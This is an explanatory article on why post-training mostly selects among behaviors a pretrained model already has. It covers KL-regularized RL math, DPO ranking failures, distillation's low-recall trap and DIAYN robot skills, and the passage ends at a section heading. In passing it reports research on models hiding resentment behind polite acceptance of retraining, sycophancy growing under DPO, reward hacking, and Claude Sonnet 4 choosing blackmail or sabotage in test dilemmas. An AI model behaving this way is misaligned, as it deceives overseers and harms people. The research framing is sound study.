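# When feedback can only select among behaviors an AI system already has

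## What does feedback change in a pretrained system?

Developers build most current AI assistants in two steps. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue almost any kind of document. Then they adjust the network with demonstrations and feedback. For feedback, people, other models or automatic checkers score outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Some robot controllers go through the same two steps, with movements in place of text. Feedback can only reward outputs that are scored, and these mostly come from the system itself. If the behavior the developers want almost never appears among them, the reward goes to the closest behavior that does.

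Suppose trainers want an assistant to accept being corrected, retrained or switched off because it sees the value of human oversight. Theorists studied this property, called corrigibility, before there were language models to test, as *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) recounts. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigible goals as goals that let people make changes through designated channels. But the model learned its characters from novels, film scripts and forum arguments, which are full of obedient servants, flattering courtiers and resentful captives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists comfort with being turned off or modified among the traits that seldom appear in fiction.

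Suppose raters compare two replies to the message "We are retraining you tomorrow." One reply objects at length. The other agrees politely, with some warmth about the importance of oversight, and wins every time. The intended kind of assistant would write the winning reply, but so would a servile one or a flatterer, and a resentful one might too if it thought it wiser to hide its resentment. Because the comparison doesn't distinguish between these characters, training may well strengthen whichever one the model produces most readily.

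### The training stages

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers show it documents and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next, which produces a base model. The model learns a great deal this way because good prediction requires it. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a grasp of multiplication, and continuing a story about two rivals for a job requires some model of what each of them wants.

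A base model is a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation correctly names George W. Bush but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that the method does not specify where the answers come from. They may come from people, a stronger model, or a search procedure, and answers from outside the model can contain behavior that it would rarely or never have produced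 itself.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings so that it can score outputs no annotator has seen. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, keeps the model near its starting point. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the procedure "fiddly" and lists reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the trainers wanted, among its documented failures.

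Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a reward model. It makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, and the model need not have written either answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still samples and scores the model's answers, but it replaces human judgment with a check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against tests.

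Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. In many of its DPO pairs, the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 sided with users in order to please them. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, although the comparisons were not about flattery, and it stayed high through the last stage. Training on the large-against-small pairs alone produced more of this flattery than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

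### What it means for a system to have a behavior

A system's repertoire is the set of behaviors it can produce in practice. We specify "in practice" because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly every sequence of tokens, so strictly speaking it can produce almost anything. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for much the same idea, meaning what a model can reach with finite sampling, search and training. Selection is training that makes a behavior in the repertoire more likely, and many papers call it elicitation. Construction, which Li and Liu call creation, adds a new behavior to the repertoire.

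The target behavior is what the trainers want the system to do, including in situations that training never covered. A substitute is a different behavior that earns similar feedback in training, like the flatterer's in the case above.

Two models can fit the same training data yet behave differently outside it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on identical chats expressing tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on synthetic documents that explained those tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second leaned toward pro-American positions on economic and cultural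 questions. The chats were demonstrations rather than ratings, but a rater who saw only answers about cheese would have had no basis for preferring one copy to the other.

Whether a behavior belongs to the repertoire depends first on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, will write a poem about cats when asked in a chat window. When Marks and colleagues gave it the same request as bare text, without the formatting that marks a user's turn, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file. They also describe earlier work in which placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question made a base model converse helpfully, with no further training.

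The sampling budget matters just as much. A behavior with a probability of one in a thousand per attempt will almost certainly not appear in a single attempt, but it has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts and is close to certain to appear in ten thousand. A behavior with a probability of one in a billion has only about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in ten thousand attempts. A tester with a small budget would report both behaviors as missing.

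Feedback also depends on who or what judges the outputs, and judges differ more than one might expect. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of a Llama 3 model on 1,000 general chat-style examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The chat-tuned copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the math-tuned copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the chat-tuned copy's responses 84.4 percent of the time and the math-tuned copy's 0.24 percent. Feedback from GPT-4o would therefore have rewarded the style of the responses over their correctness.

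### Abilities and dispositions

Solving a math problem is an ability, while being honest even when honesty puts it at a disadvantage is a disposition of a system. A system may be able to tell the truth and still not tend to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, which this literature usually calls a "propensity". Evaluation has concentrated on abilities, although alignment worries are mostly about dispositions.

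The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of testing, in which the chance of success rises steadily with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the rise, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

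P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is likely only between the limits b₁ and b₂, and A scales the peak to 1. One example offers a choice between ten dollars for certain, a one-in-two chance of thirty, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of five hundred. The middle option has the highest expected value. A reckless system chooses the five hundred and an overcautious one chooses the ten, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with abilities predicted better than using either alone.

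Accepting correction is plausibly an example of this. An assistant that never yields is dangerous, but anyone can misuse one that yields to everybody, so *The Pushback Paradox* examines which models accept correction without being exploitable.

It is also harder to tell whether a model already has a disposition. For a math problem, one can sample a thousand answers and count the correct ones, but no single output is a disposition. "Please go ahead and correct me" may be among the sentences a model is most likely to write, but that tells us little about what the model will do when correction would keep it from a goal it is pursuing.

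*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced invented dilemmas where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would serve its goals. The model was clearly able to refrain. Yet fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Both results came from supervised training, but the paper reports similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. It hypothesizes that where safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story.

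### How the idea developed

The idea that post-training selects among existing behaviors goes back to 2022 and 2023, when Jacob Andreas, the pseudonymous writer janus, Murray Shanahan and others described language models as simulators of the people and characters in their training text. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what a base model believes or wants, since it can continue the speech of an honest person or a swindler equally well. Marks and colleagues do not claim that their version, in which post-training refines one such character into the assistant, is original.

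In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

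That result reflects how models were evaluated at the time. Judges of open-ended chat respond strongly to style, which is what the hypothesis expects a few examples to teach. The chat-style examples that did poorly on math in the comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues were LIMA's own thousand. In the wider test, which covered several model families, accuracy kept rising as a power of the number of fine-tuning examples. Formatting errors largely disappeared after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise found that shallow changes to a base model were enough for safety and for removing toxic language but left a gap on math and truthfulness tests.

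Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the critics and the defenders were arguing over undefined terms. They measure how superficial an adaptation is by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when given access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so their figures are upper bounds. Some are very low. A program of only 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent on grade-school math, where none of the three pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6 percent without adaptation.

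They also compared stages of training. With the smaller Olmo 3 7B, no program they tried got an untrained network past 1.1 percent. The pretrained network reached 67.6 percent, but only with a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than ten thousand bits added little. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. Two things weaken the comparison. Post-training had included practice problems from the same math test, which may explain part of the drop in program length (they ran two further tasks for this reason), and they set no threshold at which an adaptation stops being superficial. The hypothesis therefore holds only as a matter of degree. *Represented but misread* (2026) narrows it further. In some models, including Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, post-training reduced the information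 available at the point where the model gives its answer. For those models, the hypothesis holds for how the model represents a text but not for the model as a whole.

The elicitation account keeps the emphasis on pretraining but drops the word "superficial". Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from Lambert's newsletter, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model. It compares this to the work of Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a chassis and an engine, then gain most of their speed by refining the rest of the car. The main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can raise math scores more than training on millions of worked examples. We would expect this if the behavior were already latent, but it doesn't prove that it was. The essay also acknowledges that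 post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

Marks and colleagues consider the extent to which post-training only elicits existing abilities very poorly understood, and they cite findings on both sides. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to have acquired the skill from scratch. Knowing which training method was used does not settle the question either. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, sorts stages by whether they widen what a model can produce, reshape what it already does or consolidate earlier gains, and notes that real systems often interleave these stages. According to Li and Liu, supervised fine-tuning can build new behaviors when its examples come from a more capable source, and reinforcement learning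 under a strong KL penalty may only select among existing ones.

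## Why can reward fail to reach a behavior the system almost never produces?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact best solution on paper, and in that solution every behavior starts from the probability it already had. Take a single prompt. The reference model gives each possible reply y a probability π₀(y), and each reply earns a reward R(y). Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

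average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's replies, using natural logarithms. The number β determines how strongly the KL term penalizes departures from the reference model.

### The reweighting formula

An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation attaches that condition to the objective with a multiplier λ. It then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

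R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Reward acts only as a multiplier on a reply's old probability, so a reply that starts at zero stays at zero however good it is. Giving such a reply any probability would make the KL term infinite.

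A behavior usually covers many replies, such as all the different ways to accept a correction politely. If these replies all earn the same reward, they have the same multiplier, so the formula also holds for their combined probability.

To compare a target behavior a with a common behavior b, divide one optimum by the other. Z cancels, and Li and Liu write the result in logarithms:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

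The target behavior a becomes more likely than the common behavior b only if its reward advantage, R(a) − R(b), exceeds β times the log of the prior odds against it, log(π₀(b)/π₀(a)).

Suppose β is 0.1, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the common reply has probability 0.7. If the target has probability 0.0001, the common reply is 7,000 times as likely. The log of 7,000 is about 8.85, so the target needs a reward advantage of about 0.1 × 8.85, or 0.89, to become equally likely. That is possible only if the target's reward is close to 1 and the common reply's is close to 0. If the target has probability 10⁻¹², the common reply is 700 billion times as likely, and the target needs an advantage of about 2.73, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. In this example, the target can catch up only if its starting probability is at least roughly one in 31,000.

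| Target's starting probability | Reward advantage needed | Expected appearances in 100,000 samples | Probability at the optimum if only the target earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.42 | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.89 | 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.35 | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.73 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002% |

The last column is optimistic because it is based on every other reply earning nothing, whereas a substitute earns nearly as much as the target. If the common reply scores 0.8 and the one-in-10,000 target scores 1, the advantage of 0.2 multiplies the target's odds by about 7.4. The common reply goes from being 7,000 times as likely as the target to about 950 times as likely, even though the target scores higher throughout.

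If two behaviors earn exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that lowering β doesn't help, because β only scales differences in reward. Such ties are common when a checker marks answers only as right or wrong. *SAGE* (2026) describes the effect in that setting as a systematic neglect of correct solutions that were rare to begin with, even though they may use a different line of reasoning.

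The corrigible assistant and the servile one also get the same reward when both give the polite reply about retraining. If we think of the model as a mixture of characters, rewarding that reply makes both characters more likely but doesn't change the ratio between them, which earlier training set.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix for ties among good replies. Their method anchors on a good reply that the reference model often gives, then raises the reward of other good replies in proportion to how rare they are. In the example above, making the one-in-10,000 target as likely as an equally good common reply again takes an added reward of 0.89. The method works only if the rare reply turns up and the scorer rates it as good.

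### Behaviors that training never samples

The zero in the formula is mostly a limiting case. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. Sampling settings that discard the least likely tokens set their probabilities to exactly zero. Even without those settings, probabilities can easily become very small. A reply that depends on twelve choices in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of 10⁻¹².

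In practice, the relevant set is the effective support, meaning the outputs whose probability exceeds some small threshold. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of it for test questions, counting a question as accessible if the probabilities of all the correct answers the model could give in one sample add up to more than a threshold ε. This sum matters because any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, even when the model often gives the same answer in slightly different words.

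The optimum is calculated as if reward acted on every possible reply at once, but a real algorithm scores only the replies it samples. In 100,000 samples, the one-in-10,000 target would appear about ten times, giving training something to strengthen. The 10⁻¹² target would have a one in ten million chance of appearing even once.

A weaker penalty doesn't remove the sampling obstacle. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, the 10⁻¹² target needs a reward advantage of only about 0.03 for the ideal optimum to favor it, but the samples would almost certainly never contain it.

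Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for a simplified family of models, roughly those in which training adjusts only the final layer. Their coverage coefficient is the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y), the ratio of how often the optimum gives a reply to how often the reference model does. Informally, it's the number of replies one must draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance. In the worst case, any algorithm that samples from the models must draw at least as many replies, up to constant factors, as the smaller of this coefficient and exp(Rmax/β), where Rmax is the highest possible reward. With β at 0.1 and rewards up to 1, exp(Rmax/β) is about 22,000. Lowering β lets the optimum depart further from the reference model, which can increase the amount of sampling needed.

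Their results also distinguish the number of replies that must be scored from the number that must be sampled. An algorithm that seeks out varied and informative replies can greatly reduce the scoring, but the bound on sampling still applies. Under additional assumptions, however, exploring one step at a time makes the required sampling depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole replies. For the reply with twelve one-in-ten choices, that would mean roughly ten attempts at each step instead of a trillion attempts at the whole reply, if something can tell which steps are promising.

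### Rewards too small to outweigh the penalty

Even if a lucky sample contains the target, the reward must outweigh the KL penalty. Moving a model entirely onto a behavior with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p). At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 for the one-in-10,000 target and 2.76 for the 10⁻¹² target, against a maximum reward of 1. Abandoning half of what the reference model did incurs a penalty of only 0.07.

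The penalty therefore discourages new behavior much more than it protects old behavior. *ARMOR* (2026) reports both effects in language-model training. Under standard penalties, the models lost useful lines of reasoning that the reference model had, and performance suffered. Under a very strong penalty (β = 1), training was stable because the model hardly changed, but this also prevented the exploration it needed to improve.

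*ARMOR* attributes the loss of behaviors to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the new model's replies, while forward KL averages over the reference model's replies and so penalizes dropped behaviors more. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the direction alone explains much. They find that with weak penalties and equal rewards, the optimum under either version tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

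Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe the penalty obstacle for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. In this setting, PPO subtracts a penalty of β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward of each reply y. They observe that this penalty grows without limit as π₀(y) approaches zero, and so overwhelms any reward.

The deduction, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), grows as π₀(y) shrinks if π(y) stays fixed. But training begins with the two models identical, so the ratio is 1, the deduction is zero, and the first sample of the target behavior receives its full reward. The deduction grows as the target becomes more common. At β = 0.1, it cancels a reward of 1 once the target is about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. If the target's initial probability is 10⁻¹², this happens when its probability reaches about two in a hundred million.

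### Preference pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order

Direct preference optimization can avoid the sampling obstacle, because the preferred reply in a pair may come from a person or another model. It has a different difficulty. Call the preferred reply w and the other l. For each pair, DPO computes

z = β · [log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π₀(w)/π₀(l))]

and minimizes the loss −log σ(z), where σ is again the S-shaped curve. The loss falls as the trained model favors w more than the reference model did. It can fall a long way while the trained model still finds l more likely than w.

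In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show that the preferred reply becomes at least as likely as the rejected one exactly when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc) or below, where c is the log of the ratio of the rejected reply's probability to the preferred reply's under the reference model. Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the rejected reply a probability of 0.7, a preferred reply that starts at 0.0001 becomes as likely as the rejected one when the loss reaches about 0.35. For a preferred reply that starts at 10⁻¹², the loss has to fall to about 0.06.

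Cha and Cho go further and argue that such pairs give almost no training signal. The strength of the signal, measured as the gradient with respect to log(π(w)/π(l)), is β · σ(−z). In their example, the trained model gives the two replies about equal probability, while the reference model gives l a much higher probability than w. z is then large, so the gradient is close to zero.

When DPO starts from the reference model, as it usually does, the two log ratios cancel, z is 0, and the gradient is β/2 however rare the preferred reply is. The gradient fades only as the trained model improves on the reference. With β at 0.1, when the preferred reply becomes more likely than the rejected one, the gradient is still 58 percent of its initial size if the preferred reply started at one in 10,000, and 12 percent if it started at 10⁻¹². A larger β makes the gradient fade much more. At 0.7, the value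 Cha and Cho used in their language-model experiments, the one-in-10,000 reply would have only 0.4 percent of the initial gradient left at that point. The practical danger is that training slows down and ends before the preferred reply becomes the more likely one.

In principle, DPO could make a rare reply more likely than a reward between 0 and 1 allows. Chen and colleagues derive its optimum by assuming that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two replies' scores determines the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. With β at 0.1, the one-in-10,000 reply would overtake the other reply if about 71 percent of raters preferred it, and the 10⁻¹² reply would do so if about 94 percent did. If every rater always preferred the rare reply, its lead at the optimum would have no limit.

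Real training stops far short of that. Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. By the time validation loss was lowest, after which the model began to overfit, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Zephyr-7B-DPO, a finished model they also examined, put 54 percent of test pairs in the right order after an adjustment for length, while the calculated optimum had a median of 98 percent across a range of β. A model's ranking of two given replies isn't the same as what it writes when asked, but if the preferred reply remains much less likely than its rival, the model is unlikely to write it regularly.

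### Distillation and the low-recall trap

Whether a target behavior is rare depends on the reference model, which developers partly control. They often want a small model, so they distill a larger one by training the small model on its outputs. Distillation tends to keep common behaviors and lose rare ones. If feedback comes afterwards, its reference model may have already lost the behavior the trainers want. Cha and Cho call this the low-recall trap, where recall means how much of the original range of behavior a model still covers. Training rarely samples the lost behavior, and the comparison with the reference hinders its return. Cha and Cho recommend applying feedback before distilling.

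The first test uses points on a plane. Eight clusters, arranged in a three-by-three grid with the center missing, stand for eight behaviors, one of which is the target. A model with six clusters learns from samples of all eight, and a distilled model with four or three clusters learns from the six-cluster model. In the illustrated case, distillation lowered overall recall (the average log density the model assigns to points from the true clusters) from −2.01 to −2.96. It also lowered the average log density of the model's own points under the target cluster from −34.8 to −51.5. This illustration appears to use stronger sharpening than the main runs. The six-cluster model also produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model.

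Cha and Cho then trained both kinds of model toward the target with PPO, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's learned baseline with an average reward. They ran each setting 20 times. Applying feedback before distillation gave higher rewards and a closer match to the target in nearly every setting. With PPO, the distill-first models soon leveled off, and more training did not fix this. At β of 1 or more, they sometimes covered the eight clusters better on average, but they did so by spreading points indiscriminately, and they missed the target.

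Unlike an all-or-nothing test, the toy setup gives some reward for near misses. A point 1.5 units from the target's center still earns about 0.11 out of a possible 10, and a cluster can drift toward higher reward, so even a model that lacks the target cluster gets a faint indication of where to go. A wrong proof, by contrast, usually earns nothing for being close.

The second test used SmolLM2, a family of small language models, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model serving as the true distribution. Cha and Cho sampled ten million texts from it, all beginning with the word "The", and trained a 360-million-parameter model on them. They then distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters, sampling at a slightly lower temperature, which favors more likely tokens. For the reward, they trained another 135-million-parameter model on samples drawn at an even lower temperature and scored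 texts by the likelihood that model assigned them.

Averaged over three runs with PPO, the small model that received feedback before distillation scored higher on reward, match to the target and overall recall than the one that received it afterwards. With DPO, it again scored higher on reward and match to the target, but its overall recall was slightly lower. In the PPO runs, the 360-million-parameter model had already surpassed the finished distill-first model on reward and match to the target after receiving feedback, before its final distillation.

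This supports the recommended order but is weaker evidence about rare behavior. The two reference models differed in size as well as in recall, so the larger one may have been better at learning from feedback. The reward also came from a model trained on low-temperature samples, which concentrate on the most common kinds of text. The toy experiment tests the recovery of a lost behavior more directly. Cha and Cho note that the language models were small, the reward was noise-free, and there was only one prompt.

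### Four regimes

Li and Liu sort post-training into four regimes according to where the target behavior lies relative to what a model can reach. In the first, demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the target often, and the demonstrations or preferences cover it well. Much of the training for format, tone and following instructions may belong here. In this regime, supervised examples and reward have much the same effect, because both stabilize behavior that is already common.

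In the second regime, tail reweighting, the target behavior is rare in a single attempt but appears with enough samples. Wu and colleagues give a clear example with ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning. On a set of dice puzzles, its starting model solved none in one attempt, 54 percent within 2,048 attempts and all of them within 8,192. ProRL solved 18 percent in one attempt and all of them within 32. Someone who looked only at single attempts would conclude that training had created the skill.

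In barrier-crossing discovery, the third regime, success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, such as a long proof or a program that works only when several parts are in place. Ordinary sampling rarely completes the chain, so reward on the final result has few successes to strengthen. Li and Liu argue that training has to change how the model produces attempts. A search procedure can save promising partial attempts, a checker can reward useful steps, and tools can bring in information the model lacks. They accept that reinforcement learning can create capabilities when combined with such mechanisms.

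In the fourth regime, called unsupported, the reference model gives the target zero probability, so reweighting by reward leaves it at zero. Softmax models never assign exactly zero, so in practice this means a target too rare to sample within the available budget, like the one with probability 10⁻¹² and a budget of 100,000 samples. Li and Liu stress that unsupported does not mean "impossible forever". More pretraining, new data or a different architecture may bring the target within reach, but these do more than reweight the behaviors the model already has.

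The boundaries between regimes, like the limits of a repertoire, depend on the model, the sampling method, the scoring and the budget. Li and Liu offer their version of effective support as a diagnostic idea, and there is no single agreed way to estimate it.

### Real training and the ideal optimum

The formula describes the best possible result near one fixed reference model. Trainers who periodically replace the reference with the newly trained model can move the support from round to round. Even with a fixed reference, real training departs from the formula because it adjusts parameters that all replies share. An update that makes one sampled reply more likely also changes the probabilities of unsampled replies.

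Researchers have found that DPO, for example, can make both the preferred and the rejected reply in a pair less likely. Chen and colleagues note that the lost probability must then go to replies outside the training data, and those replies may be undesirable. If the two replies in a pair had the highest rewards of all possible replies, the ideal optimum would not make both less likely, but the training data contain no information about most other replies.

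Wu and colleagues prove that if right-or-wrong rewards only reweighted the reference model's answers, training could not lower the chance of at least one success in k attempts on any question. But in their experiments, that chance often fell. With the full sampling budget, a later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes may be luck, since a rare success can appear in one batch of samples and not in the next. Luck is a poor explanation for the results on a set of puzzles called power_function, where the starting model solved everything within 32 attempts and the first ProRL model solved only 90 percent even after 1,024.

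The 48 gains are harder to interpret than the losses. Reweighting alone could have made very rare answers common enough for sampling to find them. The model could also have learned something on other questions that carried over through shared parameters. A count of successes can't distinguish between these explanations.

Limits on what a model can represent also matter. Lambert shows that maximizing reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the trained model to the ideal distribution. If the model can't match that distribution exactly, it may settle on one part of it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with bigram models, which choose each token by looking only at the one before. Across eight random base models with β at 0.02, training raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6 percent but lost most of their variety.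 The trained models ended at an average distance of 0.70 from the ideal distribution, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, while other bigram models came as close as 0.36.

Li and Liu grant that the path of optimization can strongly affect the outcome, and treat the formula as a description of the final probabilities rather than of how the parameters change to produce them. This distinction matters most for new situations, because the formula treats each prompt separately. If all replies to a prompt earn the same reward, the formula predicts no change from the reference model on that prompt. Trained models do change on such prompts, as the two Llama copies did when chats about cheese shifted their views on art and economic policy. Because the same parameters are used for every prompt, training can spread a behavior well beyond the prompts that received feedback.

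## What happens when a robot can only choose among learned skills?

Feedback training can change a language model in ways the reweighting formula leaves out. Selection is easier to isolate in some simulated robots, whose controller, called a skill-conditioned policy, takes a skill code as an extra input and behaves differently for each code. If trainers freeze the controller and use feedback only to pick the code, feedback can only select among behaviors the controller has already learned.

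### Practicing without a task

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced an influential way to train such a policy, known as DIAYN. The robot practices in simulation with no task and no reward from people. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill code z at random, for example a number from 1 to 50, and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Run the policy, which takes the robot's current state and z as inputs and outputs an action.
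3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess z from the states the robot visits.
4. Reward the policy for reaching states where the discriminator guesses well, with a small bonus for acting randomly.

The reward for a state s is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct code and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With 50 equally likely codes, the reward is 0 if the state gives no information about the code and log 50, or about 3.9, if it identifies the code with certainty. Running left under code 7 is therefore rewarded only if the other codes rarely take the robot to the same states. The bonus for randomness spreads the skills further apart, because two erratic skills that stay close together are hard to distinguish.

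The half cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. Eysenbach and colleagues write that choosing the skill with the largest reward is often enough to do well on a task.

That did not work for the ant, a four-legged robot. It learned many curved paths, but none of its skills made it run straight ahead. On the usual forward-running task, no skill scored above 1,000, while an ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000 because the task gives a bonus for survival.

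The half cheetah had a similar problem with imitation. Given a recording of an expert's movements, the method picks the skill most likely to have produced those states. This worked for standing upright, flipping and faceplanting, but not for a handstand. The method returns the closest skill even when no skill is close. In 600 further imitation tests, the discriminator's score predicted well how far the copy would stray from the original, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest not attempting safety-critical tasks when the score is low. A robot with 5 skills imitated less accurately than one with 50.

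### The two parts of a shortfall

Suppose a robot has skills for walking at 0.5, 1 and 2 meters per second, and the user wants 3. Let V be the value of a behavior to the user, π* the best possible behavior, z* the best skill in the repertoire, and ẑ the skill that feedback picks. Then

V(π*) − V(ẑ) = [V(π*) − V(z*)] + [V(z*) − V(ẑ)]

The first bracket is the repertoire gap and the second is the selection gap. If value falls by one point for each meter per second away from 3, and feedback picks the 1-meter-per-second skill, the total shortfall is 2 points. The repertoire gap is one point, because the robot's fastest skill is 2 meters per second, and the selection gap is the other, because feedback didn't pick that skill.

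More comparisons reduce only the selection gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with these values prefers the 2-meter skill to the 1-meter skill about 73 percent of the time, so a single comparison between them picks the wrong one about 27 percent of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 5 percent of the time with 11 comparisons and less than once in 100,000 with 101. The expected shortfall falls from 1.27 with one comparison to 1.05 with 11 and almost exactly 1 with 101, and further comparisons cannot bring it below 1.

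The comparisons do not reveal the remaining point either. A user who wanted exactly 2 meters per second would give the same answers with the same frequencies, because the three skills differ in value by the same amounts for both users. Detecting the repertoire gap would require asking how close the best skill comes to what the user wanted.

A robot can do a little more by switching between frozen skills than by using any one of them alone. If it divides its time equally between the 1-meter and 2-meter skills, it averages 1.5 meters, which isn't on the original list, but no schedule averages more than 2. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second controller to choose a new skill every 100 steps for the ant and every 10 steps for the half cheetah. The ant learned to visit a series of waypoints and the half cheetah learned to jump hurdles, and both did better than several standard methods that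 learned the tasks directly.

### Which tasks the discovered skills can serve

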